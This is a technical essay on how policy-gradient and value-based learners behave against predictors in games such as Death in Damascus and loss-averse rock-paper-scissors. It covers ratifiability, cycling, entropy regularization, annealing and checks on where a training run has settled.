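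The outward spiral in the loss-averse game takes the learner from one corner to the next. Near rock, paper's probability grows at rate 1 and scissors' probability shrinks at rate 10. If the learner stays near rock for 10 units of time, scissors' probability takes about 100 units to recover once the learner reaches paper, and each later stay is about ten times as long as the one before. The return is close to 0 near the corners and dips to about −2.25 between them. Because the stays keep getting longer, the average return approaches 0, the highest possible. The learner does better by cycling than by converging to the ratifiable policy, which earns −3.

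A learner that samples its actions would probably not complete many cycles. It would soon give the next move so little probability that it would never sample that move. Every round would then be a draw with a reward of 0, so REINFORCE would not change the policy.

### When a ratifiable policy attracts

The three cases are instances of a standard result in evolutionary game theory. Against a sampling predictor, if J is strictly concave (it curves downwards in every direction) and a ratifiable policy π* uses every action, the learner converges to π* from any starting point inside the simplex.

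The proof follows the relative entropy D = Σ π*(a) ln(π*(a)/π(a)), which is zero at π* and positive elsewhere. By the replicator equation, D changes at the rate

−Σ π*(a)[R(a, π) − J(π)] = (π − π*)ᵀMπ.

All actions have the same value at π*, so we can replace Mπ on the right with M(π − π*). The rate is then yᵀMy with y = π − π*, which is half the second derivative of J in the direction y. If J is strictly concave, the rate is negative, so D keeps falling until the learner reaches π*. If J is strictly convex, D keeps rising and π* repels the learner. Concavity is not necessary for convergence, since a ratifiable policy can attract nearby learners even if J curves upwards in some directions.

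The result requires J to be concave, but not to peak at π*, so it also covers the travel-cost game.

### The Repellor Problem

Continuity guarantees that a ratifiable policy exists, but a learner may still be unable to reach it. Bell and colleagues prove this with a game they call the Repellor Problem. It has three actions arranged in a circle, and the expected reward of action i is

π(i + 1) + 4 · 13³ · π(i) · (π(1) − 1/4)(π(2) − 1/4)(π(3) − 1/4),

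where action 4 means action 1. The second term applies only when all three probabilities are at least 1/4. The first term makes each action better when the next one round the circle is more likely, as in rock-paper-scissors. The second is a bonus that favours whichever actions the agent already uses most, and it is strongest near the even mixture, the only ratifiable policy.

Their theorem states that a value-based learner's policy almost surely never converges if three conditions hold. The learner must try every action infinitely often, and it must use the same learning rate for every action. Third, when two actions both keep a positive probability in the limit, the difference between their probabilities must become arbitrarily large relative to the difference between their estimated values. A softmax agent whose temperature falls to zero meets the third condition because it reacts more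 and more strongly to small differences in its estimates.

The even mixture is the only possible limit, so the proof only has to rule it out. Suppose one action is slightly more likely than the others. Near the even mixture, the bonus is worth about 5.1 times an action's own probability, so this action's reward exceeds the others' by several times its lead in probability. Its lead in the agent's estimates is much smaller than its lead in reward, so the new rewards widen the lead in the estimates and the agent moves further from the even mixture.

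The theorem doesn't cover policy-gradient learners, but the replicator equation gives a similar result. At the even mixture, the real part of the eigenvalues is about 1.53, so the learner spirals away from the centre. Once any probability is below 1/4, the bonus disappears and the game becomes rock-paper-scissors with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, where the learner spirals back towards the centre. The Poincaré–Bendixson theorem on motion in a plane implies that a path that can neither stay near the centre nor reach the edge must settle into a loop.

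### Value-based learners that never settle

Some value-based learners fail to converge even in Death in Damascus. An ε-greedy agent takes the action with the highest estimated value with probability 1 − ε and otherwise explores. Bell and colleagues point out that it can't converge to the only ratifiable policy, because it never mixes evenly between the two cities. Its action frequencies may still converge: with ε = 0.01, the agent keeps switching its favourite city and spends about half its time in each. But Death knows the current favourite, so the agent earns only 20 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.2 per round, compared with 5 for tossing a fair coin.

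Bell and colleagues prove that if these frequencies settle in a one-state game and exploration fades to zero, all the actions with a positive long-run frequency must be equally good when the agent plays each of them with certainty. In Asymmetric Death in Damascus, always staying earns 0 and always fleeing earns 5, so an ε-greedy agent whose frequencies settle can't divide its time between the cities. It ends up in Aleppo almost all the time and earns about 5, although the optimum is 6.67.

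Softmax agents can do better in this game if their temperature falls slowly. Bell and colleagues tested an agent whose temperature after n rounds was n^(−α), with at least 20,000 runs for each value of α. They counted a run as successful if, after 5,000 rounds, the agent valued going to Aleppo at 5.5 or more. Aleppo is worth 6.67 at the ratifiable policy and 5 to an agent that always goes there. The agent converged reliably when α was small enough.

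In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, softmax agents don't seem to converge even when they cool slowly. In five runs with temperature 1/log t, the probability of rock showed no sign of settling. Bell and colleagues conjecture that slow-cooling agents never converge in this game, but they have not been able to prove it. They also ran five ε-greedy agents with ε = 0.01. These agents stayed on each move for longer and longer before switching, so even the share of rounds in which they had played rock kept oscillating. Bell and colleagues believe that these frequencies have no limit, but this is also unproven.

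The lengthening periods resemble the replicator learner's lengthening stays near the corners. That learner provably doesn't converge to the even mixture, because the product rps falls. The proof doesn't carry over to value-based agents, which respond to averages over their whole history. Their behaviour is closer to fictitious play, in which each player responds to how often the other has chosen each action. Bell and colleagues note that fictitious play converges in two-player zero-sum games but can fail to converge in others. Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors isn't zero-sum, because a loss subtracts ten times as much as a win adds.

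### Large steps and late responses

With large steps, even a two-action learner can cycle. In the travel-cost game, suppose a score-function learner adds η times the action gap to x, the preference for staying over fleeing, at each step. Near p = 0.60, each step multiplies a small error in p by 1 − 0.48η. If η exceeds about 4.2, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots by more than the last. With η = 6, a learner that starts with a fair coin ends up alternating between p ≈ 0.24 and p ≈ 0.96.

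Full-gradient ascent also has a step-size limit, about η = 2 in this game, because J is guaranteed to rise only when the steps are small enough for J's curvature. Both limits are lower when Death responds more sharply. If Death follows the majority of 101 samples, the limits are about 0.5 for the score-function learner and 0.25 for the full gradient.

With three actions, even small fixed steps can matter. In rock-paper-scissors with equal stakes, each Hedge step multiplies the product rps by (Σ π(a) exp(ηR(a, π)))⁻³. This factor is below 1 away from the even mixture, because the average reward is zero and the exponential function is convex. The closed loops of continuous time therefore become outward spirals. With η = 0.1, a small deviation from the even mixture grows by about 20% each time around. If the reward is 10 for a win and −1 for a loss, the learner still spirals inward, but only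 if η is below about 0.24.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, by Gabriele Farina and Juan Carlos Perdomo, describes an extreme case of overshooting. A model predicts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. If the developer refits the model to only the latest outcome each time, its predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever. If the developer instead starts from a prediction of 0 and refits to all outcomes so far, the next predictions are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, approaching the optimum of 1/2. Later outcomes move the average less, so refitting to the whole history acts like a shrinking step size.

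A predictor that responds late can also cause oscillation. Suppose Death's probability q of going to Damascus moves towards p at the rate k(p − q), and the learner's preference x moves at the rate 1.2 − 2q. The state now has two dimensions, p and q, so it can spiral. Near p = q = 0.60, it spirals whenever k is below 1.92. With k = 0.1, each cycle takes about 29 units of time and is about a quarter the size of the one before.

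These swings die out because Death starts responding to each change in p immediately, although slowly. If he instead responds exactly to the policy of T time units ago, the swings near 0.60 grow when T exceeds about 3.3 (0.48T > π/2). Unlike a learner that estimates its updates from current rewards, one that calculates the slope of J from a correct model of Death's eventual response avoids both problems, because its updates depend only on p.

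### Averaging over a run

Even a run that cycles can satisfy a form of ratifiability on average. Integrating the replicator equation over a run of length T gives

ln π_T(a) − ln π_0(a) = T × (average of R(a, π) − J(π) over the run).

A probability can't exceed 1, so ln π_T(a) is at most 0. The average advantage of action a over the run is therefore at most ln(1/π_0(a))/T. If the agent started with π(a) = 0.2 and ran for 1,000 units of time, always taking a would have earned at most 0.0016 more per unit of time than the agent's policy did, given the predictor's actual responses. This bound holds however the predictor behaves, even if its response jumps or lags.

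A learner's regret is how much more the best fixed choice would have earned on the same sequence of rewards. No-regret algorithms keep their average regret close to zero in long runs. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* proves that if such an algorithm produces T models in turn, picking one of them at random for each deployment is performatively stable up to the average regret. This means that, on the data the randomly picked models produce, no single model would have an average loss lower than theirs by more than the average regret.

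No-regret guarantees hold even against an adversary who sees each model before choosing the data, so the proof can apply them to data that respond to the model. The observed data differ from their expected values only by noise that averages to zero. For gradient descent with convex losses, the remaining error shrinks like 1/√T. The paper also covers environments that depend on the whole history of models, such as one with a predictor that lags. There, the guarantee is that no fixed model would have done noticeably better over the actual sequence.

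A cycle can produce such a mixture by itself. Against the threshold Death, the action gap is 1.2 below p = 1/2 and −0.8 above it. With η = 0.1, a learner that starts at x = 0.01 moves to −0.07, 0.05, −0.03 and 0.09, then returns to 0.01. Its p is above 1/2 in three of every five steps, the same 60% that made the two cities equally good when the man drew his policy at random. The learner earns about 0.388 per step.

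### Drawing a policy or deploying the average

Drawing one of the policies from a run is different from deploying a single policy with their average probabilities. The learner that alternates between 0.24 and 0.96 stays in Damascus 60% of the time. A man who deployed p = 0.60 would earn 0.400, but one who drew 0.24 or 0.96 with equal probability would earn only about 0.14, because Death responds to the policy the man draws.

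The average policy earns at least as much in expectation as a randomly drawn policy when J is concave, and at most as much when J is convex. J is convex in loss-averse rock-paper-scissors. Suppose an agent draws one move at random each day and plays it all day, against an opponent that copies that day's policy. The agent always ties and earns 0, whereas playing the even mixture every day would earn it −3 on average.

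Concavity also makes the average policy π̄ ratifiable, provided the mixture is stable and the predictor samples. Stability means that no action's value under π̄ exceeds the mixture's average return, and concavity means that this average return is at most J(π̄). No action is therefore worth more than J(π̄) under π̄, which is the condition for π̄ to be ratifiable. Without concavity, a stable mixture can have an average policy that is not ratifiable. This happens in the loss-averse game when an agent draws "always rock" on 90% of days, "always scissors" on 9% and "always paper" on 1%, a stable mixture with a return of 0.

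*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves a similar result for predictive models. The result depends on a constant ρ, which grows with how strongly the data respond to the model and shrinks as the loss becomes more strongly curved. If ρ is at most 1, the average of a mixture that meets a slightly stronger stability condition is itself a stable model. If ρ is clearly above 1, finding a single stable model is PPAD-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game and probably has no efficient algorithm. A stable mixture is still easy to find. The paper's method finds one with a number of deployments that grows logarithmically with the required accuracy, whereas the no-regret approach needs polynomially many.

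Their curvature condition doesn't hold in the games here, because an agent's return is linear in its policy once the predictor's response is fixed. The argument for the travel-cost game therefore relies on the concavity of J.

### Cycles in environments with several states

When the agent makes several decisions in a row, averaging guarantees less. Mandal shows this with an environment called a survival chain, in which the agent passes through H stages and chooses between two actions at each. The same action is safe at every stage, and the other may end the run. The agent is rewarded only if it survives to the end. The environment looks at the agent's policy and sets the safe action to minimize that policy's chance of survival.

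Suppose there are two stages and the unsafe action is always fatal. An agent that chooses action 1 with probability y₁ in the first stage and y₂ in the second survives with probability y₁y₂ if action 1 is safe and (1 − y₁)(1 − y₂) if action 2 is safe. The product of these probabilities is at most 1/16, so the smaller one is at most 1/4. Under every policy, the agent therefore survives at most a quarter of the time in the environment that policy produces, and the same bound holds for every mixture of policies.

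A rival that always takes the same action does better, because under any mixture one of the actions lets it survive at least half the time. So no mixture comes close to global stability. Mandal proves a lower bound of this kind for chains of two or more stages.

Local stability is still possible. Suppose the agent draws with equal probability between two policies very close to an even mixture, one leaning slightly towards each action, so that each action is safe half the time. It survives both stages about a quarter of the time. If it changed only its first decision, to always taking action 1, it would pass each stage half the time and still survive about a quarter of the time. It gains only by changing both decisions together. With a single stage there is only one decision to change, so local and global stability are the same.

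Mandal's algorithms run a separate copy of Hedge in each state. For local stability, they weight each state's update by how often the current policy visits that state, and the error shrinks like 1/√T however the environment responds. Global stability is harder because another policy might visit the states in different proportions, and those proportions change when the transitions respond to the learner.

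An unweighted version of Hedge comes close to global stability if the transition probabilities stay within a distance ε_P of some fixed reference. With discount factor γ, the error that remains, however long the run, is at most γε_P/(1 − γ)³. Mandal describes an error of this kind as unavoidable when the learner sees only sampled trajectories. The supporting theorem shows that an error of at least γε_P/(8(1 − γ)) can remain after up to K/(24ε_P²) trajectories, where K ≥ 20 is the number of actions, but it doesn't show that this error remains with more data. The survival chain gives a smaller lower bound, proportional to ε_P², that holds for any amount of data. Mandal leaves open whether a single algorithm can achieve both the local and the global guarantee.

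## What entropy regularization changes

Many policy-gradient learners get a bonus for acting unpredictably. The bonus is τ times the policy's entropy,

H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a),

which is zero for a deterministic policy and largest for the uniform one. Developers usually add it to keep a learner exploring. Against a predictor, the bonus also changes where learning ends. It moves stationary points towards the uniform policy, pushes learners out of corners and damps cycles. All three effects grow with τ, so a bonus large enough to stop a cycle can also cost the agent a lot of reward.

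### Stationary points move towards uniform

With two actions, the slope of H with respect to p is ln((1 − p)/p) = −x, where x is the preference for action 1 over action 2. The full-gradient learner therefore stops where the slope of J equals τx, and the score-function learner stops where the action gap equals τx. The entropy bonus depends only on the learner's own policy, so the score-function update still omits the reaction term.

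In the travel-cost game, let d = p − 1/2. The slope of J is c − 4d and the action gap is c − 2d. When d is small, x is close to 4d. Solving the two equations gives

- p ≈ 1/2 + c/(4 + 4τ) for the full-gradient learner,
- p ≈ 1/2 + c/(2 + 4τ) for the score-function learner.

With c = 0.2, the learners settle at these policies and earn these returns, not counting the bonus:

| τ | Full gradient: p | Return | Score function: p | Return |
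|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.550 | 0.4050 | 0.600 | 0.4000 |
| 0.1 | 0.545 | 0.4050 | 0.583 | 0.4028 |
| 0.5 | 0.533 | 0.4044 | 0.550 | 0.4050 |
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.4037 | 0.533 | 0.4044 |
| 5 | 0.508 | 0.4015 | 0.509 | 0.4017 |

At τ = 0.5 the score-function learner reaches the unregularized optimum, while the full-gradient learner has moved away from it. The score-function learner gets there by coincidence, because the entropy bonus at τ = 0.5 contributes −2d, the same as the reaction term this learner omits. If Death's response had slope s at 1/2, the matching value would be τ = s/2.

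The bonus can replace the reaction term only where the predictor also penalizes leaning towards one action. In Newcomb's problem with payoffs of 10 and 5, the reaction term is +10 at every p. A score-function learner with τ = 5 takes only the opaque box 27% of the time and earns 6.3. A larger bonus moves it closer to 50% but never past it, so it can't earn more than 7.5. In Asymmetric Death in Damascus, the score-function learner already finds the optimum without a bonus, so any bonus moves it away.

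The effect is large in Bell and colleagues' example of an optimum that fails even weak ratifiability. The action gap there is 1 at every p, so without a bonus the score-function learner approaches p = 1 and a return of −24. With τ = 1 it stops at x = 1, or p ≈ 0.731, where the return is 0.731 − 100 × 0.231² ≈ −4.6. It would need τ = 50 to stop at the optimum, p = 0.505. A bonus of τ = 1 hardly affects the full-gradient learner, which stops at p ≈ 0.5049.

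### Corners repel

The entropy bonus adds −τx to the slope in p. As p approaches 0, x goes to minus infinity, so the slope grows without limit. No deterministic policy is therefore a stationary point in p. Chen and Huang prove a version of this for environments with many states, showing that at every stationary point of the regularized return, each action has at least some fixed positive probability in each state.

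The entropy bonus only partly fixes the slowness of softmax learners near corners. At p = 0.01 in the travel-cost game, x is −4.6, so a bonus with τ = 0.5 adds 2.3 to a slope of 2.16. With the bonus, plain softmax takes about 27 units of time to reach p = 0.25, compared with 51 without it. Learning is still slow because the factor p(1 − p) multiplies the whole update, and near a corner this factor shrinks much faster than |x| grows.

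A bad stationary point can also lie close to a repelling corner. In Cooper and colleagues' twin example, always defecting (p = 0) is a local peak that earns 2.08, and the best policy, p ≈ 0.88, earns 2.19. With τ = 0.5, a full-gradient learner that starts near always defecting stops at p ≈ 0.02. This stationary point disappears only when τ exceeds about 0.80, the largest value of J′(p)/x below p = 0.36. The learner then reaches p ≈ 0.79 from every start and earns 2.14.

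### Cycles lose energy

With the bonus, the replicator equation for a score-function learner that follows the natural gradient becomes

dπ(a)/dt = π(a)[R(a, π) − τ ln π(a) − J(π) − τH(π)].

Near the uniform policy, the extra terms damp every small deviation at rate τ, which lowers the real part of each eigenvalue by τ.

In rock-paper-scissors with equal stakes, the unregularized learner moves in closed loops, so any positive τ turns the loops into inward spirals. With τ = 0.1, the learner's distance from the centre shrinks to about a third with each turn. Regularization doesn't lower the agent's payoff here, since every policy in that game earns zero.

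The bonus also damps the swings that a late response causes. In the travel-cost game at p = 0.55, a small error in x changes the action gap by −0.495 times the error. If Death responds after a delay, this correction comes late and can overshoot, but the bonus corrects the error immediately, at rate τ. With τ = 0.5, the immediate correction is stronger than the delayed one, so the swings die out however long the delay is.

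### What stability costs in the loss-averse game

In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, the unregularized learner spirals away from the even mixture because the eigenvalues there have real part 1.5. The even mixture therefore becomes stable once τ exceeds 1.5. Above about 1.64, relative entropy falls along every path, so the learner reaches the even mixture from any start inside the triangle. The entropy bonus thus makes the score-function learner converge to the policy with the lowest return in the game, −3.

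With a smaller bonus, both the centre and the corners repel the learner, so it settles into a loop. For small τ, we can calculate how well it does. Near rock, let v = −τ ln π(a) for each of the other two moves. Paper is winning, so its v falls at the rate τ(1 + v). Scissors is losing, so its v rises from 0 at the rate τ(10 − v). After a stay of length T near rock, scissors has v = 10(1 − exp(−τT)). In a steady loop, paper must have started from this same value and fallen to 0, which requires (1 + v)exp(−τT) = 1. The solution is v = 9 and T = ln(10)/τ.

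The agent loses reward mainly while it crosses from one corner to the next. Between rock and paper, the probability p of paper grows at the rate p(1 − p)(1 + 9p) and the return is −9p(1 − p). The total over one crossing is therefore the integral of −9/(1 + 9p) from 0 to 1, or −ln 10. Dividing by T gives an average return of about −τ. With τ = 0.1, the learner keeps cycling and earns about −0.1, and with τ = 2 it converges and earns −3. (These figures assume exact average updates. A learner that samples would almost never try the rare moves near a corner.)

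The full-gradient learner needs a larger bonus before it accepts the even mixture. At the centre, the curvature of J in a direction y is 9 times the squared length of y, and the curvature of τH is −3τ times the same quantity. The even mixture is therefore a local peak of J + τH only if τ exceeds 3. To be the best policy overall, it must also beat policies that favour one move. The strongest rival near the threshold is (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), which has a return of −2.25 and an entropy of 0.868, compared with −3 and 1.099 for the even mixture. The two tie when

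τ = 0.75/(1.099 − 0.868) ≈ 3.25.

Physicists know this objective from the mean-field Potts model of magnetism, in which each particle takes one of q states and every pair of particles has lower energy if their states match. With q = 3, J + τH is the negative of the model's free energy at inverse temperature 9/τ, up to scale and a constant. *1D Three-state mean-field Potts model with first- and second-order phase transitions* (2012) gives a formula for the critical inverse temperature that equals 4 ln 2 for three states, which again gives τ ≈ 3.25. According to *Equi-Energy sampling does not converge rapidly on the mean-field Potts model* (2019), the uniform state stays locally favoured over a range of temperatures just below the critical one. Here, that range is τ from 3 to 3.25.

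Policies that favour one move remain local peaks until τ reaches about 3.28, where they vanish. That leaves these ranges:

| τ | Score-function learner | Full-gradient learner |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | cycles | favours one move |
| 1.5 to 3 | even mixture | favours one move |
| 3 to 3.28 | even mixture | either, depending on the start |
| Above 3.28 | even mixture | even mixture |

At τ = 2, for example, the full-gradient learner plays its favourite move 97% of the time and earns −0.23.

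### Logit equilibria

The score-function learner stops at an interior policy when R(a, π) − τ ln π(a) is the same for every action. Solving for the probabilities gives

π(a) = exp(R(a, π)/τ) / Σ exp(R(b, π)/τ).

Economists call a policy that satisfies this equation a logit equilibrium, the best-known kind of quantal response equilibrium. The agent is more likely to choose better actions but still chooses worse ones, and τ determines how often. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021) shows that these equilibria exist in every game with positive exploration rates, and that they are exactly the interior stationary points of a smoothed form of Q-learning. When the exploration rate is zero, this form of Q-learning reduces to the replicator equation.

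A logit equilibrium is approximately ratifiable. The policy maximizes its average reward plus τ times its entropy, with the predictor's response held fixed. Entropy is at most ln n for n actions, so no action can beat the policy's average reward by more than τ ln n. With three actions and τ = 0.1, this bound is about 0.11.

The full-gradient learner stops at a policy that satisfies the same equation, with the slopes g(a) in place of the action values. Against a sampling predictor, these slopes are the entries of (M + Mᵀ)π, so this policy is a logit equilibrium of the game in which each player receives the sum of both payoffs. As τ shrinks, the learner's stationary points approach those of J, but they need not become ratifiable.

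### Lowering the temperature

Annealing, which starts with a large τ and gradually lowers it to zero, is a natural way to get the benefits of the bonus without its bias. *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024) cites a result that, at high enough temperatures, smoothed Q-learning in any finite game has a unique interior fixed point and converges to it. If the learner starts at that point and τ falls slowly, the learner follows the point as long as it exists and stays stable.

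Annealing works in the travel-cost game, where the learners follow their points from 0.50 to 0.55 and 0.60. In the twin example, it also helps the full-gradient learner find a better peak. If τ starts above 0.80, the learner reaches the upper stationary point from any initial p, then follows it to p ≈ 0.88 as τ falls.

But the point that a learner follows need not lead to the best policy. Suppose an agent and a sampling predictor each choose between a joint project and working alone. The project pays the agent 3 if both choose it and nothing otherwise, while working alone always pays 2. Both deterministic policies are ratifiable, but always choosing the project earns 3 rather than 2. If p is the probability that the agent chooses the project, the action gap is 3p − 2, which is −0.5 at p = 1/2. The score-function learner therefore starts slightly below 1/2 and, as τ falls, follows a path to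 always working alone. The slope of J is 6p − 2, which is +1 at p = 1/2, so the full-gradient learner follows a path to always choosing the project.

Stationary points can also appear and disappear as τ changes. *Catastrophe by Design in Population Games* (2020) proves that in a population learning to choose between two options, the number and stability of stationary points change at a critical temperature. A temporary increase in temperature can therefore have a permanent effect. In a two-player example from *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017), the first player's policy starts at 0.05. Raising that player's temperature until only one equilibrium remains, then lowering it to its original value, leaves the policy at about 0.997.

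The full-gradient learner in loss-averse rock-paper-scissors shows the same dependence on history. As τ falls, the learner stays at the even mixture until τ reaches 3, although policies that favour one move are better once τ drops below 3.25. Then any small imbalance grows, and the probability of one move jumps from 1/3 to about 0.81. If τ rises again, the learner keeps favouring that move until τ passes 3.28.

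For the score-function learner in that game, annealing loses the even mixture at τ = 1.5 and the learner starts to cycle. In the Repellor Problem, where the unregularized eigenvalues have a real part of 1.53, the only ratifiable policy becomes unstable when τ falls below 1.53. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) makes the general point about players whose choices become more precise with experience. The usual view is that play then approaches a Nash equilibrium, but in some games learning converges well only up to a largest precision. (Precision is 1/τ in the notation used here.)

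The instability sometimes produces a stable cycle instead of ever-longer stays near the corners. *Multiple equilibria and limit cycles in evolutionary games with Logit Dynamics* (Hommes and Ochea, 2012) reports such cycles in three-strategy games where the population keeps moving towards its logit response. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes an example in which the interior point is attracting when the noise level is above about 0.07, and a stable cycle replaces it at lower noise levels.

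### Bell and colleagues' cooling experiment

Softmax value learners choose actions by the logit formula, using estimated rather than true values, even though they receive no entropy bonus. If the temperature is fixed and the estimates become accurate, they stop at the same logit equilibria as the regularized score-function learner. Lowering their temperature is therefore a form of annealing.

Bell and colleagues tested this in Asymmetric Death in Damascus, with a temperature of n^(−α) after n rounds. They ran 20,000 agents for each exponent α in steps of 0.025, and another 510,000 for each exponent between 0.5 and 0.55 in steps of 0.005. Slow cooling succeeded reliably, but the success rate had a kink at α = 0.5. The kink appeared consistently in their experiments, and they don't believe it is an artefact.

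Noise is a more likely cause of the failures than the average dynamics. The action gap in this game is 5 − 15p, so the average dynamics have exactly one logit equilibrium at each temperature, and it is stable. An average of n rewards typically has an error proportional to 1/√n. If α is below 1/2, the temperature eventually exceeds this error and the policy responds smoothly to the estimates. If α is above 1/2, errors in the estimates can become large relative to the temperature, and the agent may almost stop trying one city. At α = 0.5, the temperature after 5,000 rounds is about 0.014. An agent that then valued Damascus 0.2 below Aleppo would go there with a probability of less than one in a million, so it would hardly ever get the chance to correct a mistaken estimate. This would explain a change near 1/2, but it isn't a derivation of the kink.

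It is also unclear how far the result applies to policy-gradient learners. A value learner's preferences are its estimates divided by the temperature, so lowering the temperature magnifies any error in the estimates. A policy-gradient learner with an entropy bonus doesn't divide its preferences by a temperature, so noise affects them through the step size instead.

The same comparison helps explain why the agents in loss-averse rock-paper-scissors never settled. Near the even mixture, a small deviation z in the estimates changes the probabilities by z/(3τ) and the rewards by Mz/(3τ). The estimates move towards the rewards, so z grows when 1.5/τ exceeds 1, and the threshold is again 1.5. Bell and colleagues used a temperature of 1/log t, which is already below 1.5 in the second round. Any schedule that cools to zero eventually crosses this threshold. This supports their conjecture that slow-cooling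 agents don't converge in this game, but doesn't prove it, because the analysis ignores noise.

### Regularizers strong enough to guarantee an optimum

Instead of lowering τ, Chen and Huang ask how large it must be for every stationary point to be optimal. "Optimal" here refers to the regularized return, which includes the entropy bonus. They prove that for any two policies π₀ and π₁,

V(π₁) ≤ V(π₀) + G(π₀)/D − (μ/2)‖π₁ − π₀‖²,

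where V is the regularized return, G(π₀) is the largest gain that the gradient at π₀ predicts from a move to any other policy, and D is the smallest share of time the agent can spend in any state. At a stationary point G is zero. If μ is zero or more, no other policy can then have a higher V. The condition μ ≥ 0 is called regularizer dominance, because μ rises with τ and falls as rewards and transitions respond more strongly to the policy.

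For a single round of a game with one state and n actions, their formula reduces to

μ = τ − S − 4ε√n,

where ε limits how fast the rewards change with the policy, and S limits how fast the slopes of the rewards change. In the travel-cost game, ε = 1 and S = 0, so dominance requires τ ≥ 5.7. But J has a single peak there even without a bonus. In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, ε is about 10.5 and the condition requires τ ≥ 73, although a bonus of 3.28 already leaves only one stationary point. That point is the even mixture, so the guarantee holds in this game only when the regularized optimum has the lowest possible return.

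Chen and Huang's algorithm, called zeroth-order Frank-Wolfe, estimates the full gradient without a model of the environment's response. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Choose N random directions and move the policy a small distance forwards and backwards along each.
2. Deploy each altered policy, let the environment respond to it, and estimate the gradient from the differences in regularized return.
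3. In each state, find the action with the highest estimated slope. Move the policy a fixed fraction of the way towards taking that action almost always, while keeping a minimum probability on the others.

The minimum probability matters because the entropy gradient is unbounded at the corners. Under regularizer dominance, the algorithm finds a policy within ε of the regularized optimum with high probability, where ε is now the required accuracy. The number of policy evaluations it needs grows like 1/ε⁴, up to a logarithmic factor, so halving ε takes about 16 times as many. Mandal notes that reaching the optimum is guaranteed only under conditions such as regularizer dominance.

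Their experiment has 5 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and τ = 0.5. The reward for an action equals the probability that the agent takes it, and the transitions also depend on the policy. Their algorithm (zeroth-order Frank-Wolfe) and a repeated retraining method both start from the uniform policy. Retraining never leaves it, because the uniform policy is performatively stable. Frank-Wolfe improves both the regularized and unregularized return over 401 iterations, each with 1,000 random directions.

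This success is far outside what the guarantee covers. With five states, D is at most 0.2, so the bonus adds at most 2 to μ, while the rewards' response to the policy subtracts at least 80,000. A larger bonus wouldn't help, because the transitions also respond to the policy, and their negative contribution to μ grows with τ too.

The uniform policy is a stationary point of the regularized return in this environment. All actions have the same slope there, and all states are equally valuable, so a change in transitions has no first-order effect. An exact gradient learner would stay there, as retraining does. Zeroth-order Frank-Wolfe can leave because it moves the same fraction of the way towards the action with the highest estimated slope, however small the difference in slopes.

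The entropy bonus lowers the return in this environment. Without it, the best policy takes one action with certainty in each state and earns 1 per step, for a discounted total of 20. With τ = 0.5, the regularized optimum takes its most likely action with probability 0.92 and earns about 17.1. The uniform policy earns 5. In general, the regularized optimum's return is at most τ ln n/(1 − γ) below the best return, because entropy lies between 0 and ln n at each step. In Basu and colleagues' gridworld, the regularized variant earned much less than the unregularized one, which suggests that the loss can be substantial in practice.

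Mandal and colleagues need a similar condition for repeated retraining, where the goal is only a stable policy. They subtract (λ/2)‖d‖² from the return, where d lists how often the agent takes each action in each state, and their convergence theorem requires λ to exceed a multiple of the environment's sensitivity. For a single round of their one-state example, with ε = 0.2, λ must exceed 4.8. Retraining with λ just above 4.8 converges to a policy that chooses action a with probability 0.48 and earns 0.504, compared with 0.5 for the unregularized stable policy and 0.525 for the optimum. Setting λ = 0.2 would make the stable policy optimal, by the same kind of coincidence as in the travel-cost game, but the theorem doesn't cover a value that small.

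## Checking where a training run has ended

When a run's return stops rising, the learner may have reached the best policy, a ratifiable policy or a saddle point. It may also be crawling out of a corner or passing through a slow part of a cycle. The return curve looks flat in every case, but the following procedure can tell them apart. The tester pauses learning, then takes these steps:

1. Hold the predictor's response to the final policy fixed and estimate the value of each action. The difference between the values is the action gap.
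2. Shift the policy slightly, let the predictor respond again, and measure the change in return. This estimates the slope of J.
3. Repeat step 2 in several directions, and repeat the training from several starts, to find saddle points and minima.
4. Plot the policy over the whole run, to distinguish rest from slow cycling.

### Measuring the gap and the slope

The tester can often carry out step 1 by running the final policy unchanged and averaging the rewards for each action separately. This works when the predictor reads only the policy, because its response then doesn't depend on which action the agent draws. The trial of Bell and colleagues' self-driving car would provide suitable data.

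If the policy rarely takes an action, the tester has to force it in some rounds without letting the predictor respond to the change. Suppose a man with p = 0.55 in the travel-cost game tests each city by going there every time, and Death responds to these new policies. Staying then earns 0 and fleeing earns −0.2, which suggests a gap of 0.2, but the true gap at p = 0.55 is 0.1.

Step 2 requires the predictor to respond, so the tester deploys p + h and p − h and divides the difference in return by 2h. Chen and Huang's error bound for this kind of estimate shows the trade-off in choosing h. Dividing by a small h magnifies errors in the measured returns, but the bias from J's changing slope can grow with h.

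In the travel-cost game with a sampling Death, J is a parabola, so even h = 0.2 gives the exact slope on average. If Death instead follows the majority of 101 samples, J peaks at 0.506, where the true slope is zero, but h = 0.2 gives about 0.17. Repeating the measurement with a smaller h would reveal the error.

For interior policies, the two measurements give four cases. The examples come from the travel-cost game with a sampling Death:

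| | Action gap zero | Action gap not zero |
|---|---|---|
| Slope zero | Ratifiable stationary point (p = 0.50 when c = 0) | Unratifiable stationary point (p = 0.55 when c = 0.2) |
| Slope not zero | Ratifiable but not optimal (p = 0.60 when c = 0.2) | Neither ratifiable nor stationary (p = 0.50 when c = 0.2) |

A point where the slope is zero may not be a peak. For example, the even mixture in loss-averse rock-paper-scissors belongs in the top left cell, although it has the lowest return in the game.

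The table classifies policies rather than the learners that produced them. A score-function learner with an entropy bonus of τ = 0.5 and an unregularized full-gradient learner both stop at p = 0.55. A full-gradient learner with τ = 0.1 stops at p = 0.545, where neither the gap nor the slope of J is zero.

### Corners

At a deterministic policy, the softmax update vanishes whatever the slope, so the tester should change the probabilities directly instead of the preferences. The signs matter here, because the policy can move in only one direction. A corner is ratifiable if no unused action is better, and it is a local peak if the return falls when the agent starts to use another action. All four combinations occur in the games above:

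| Corner | Better action, given the predictor's response | Return when the policy moves inward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
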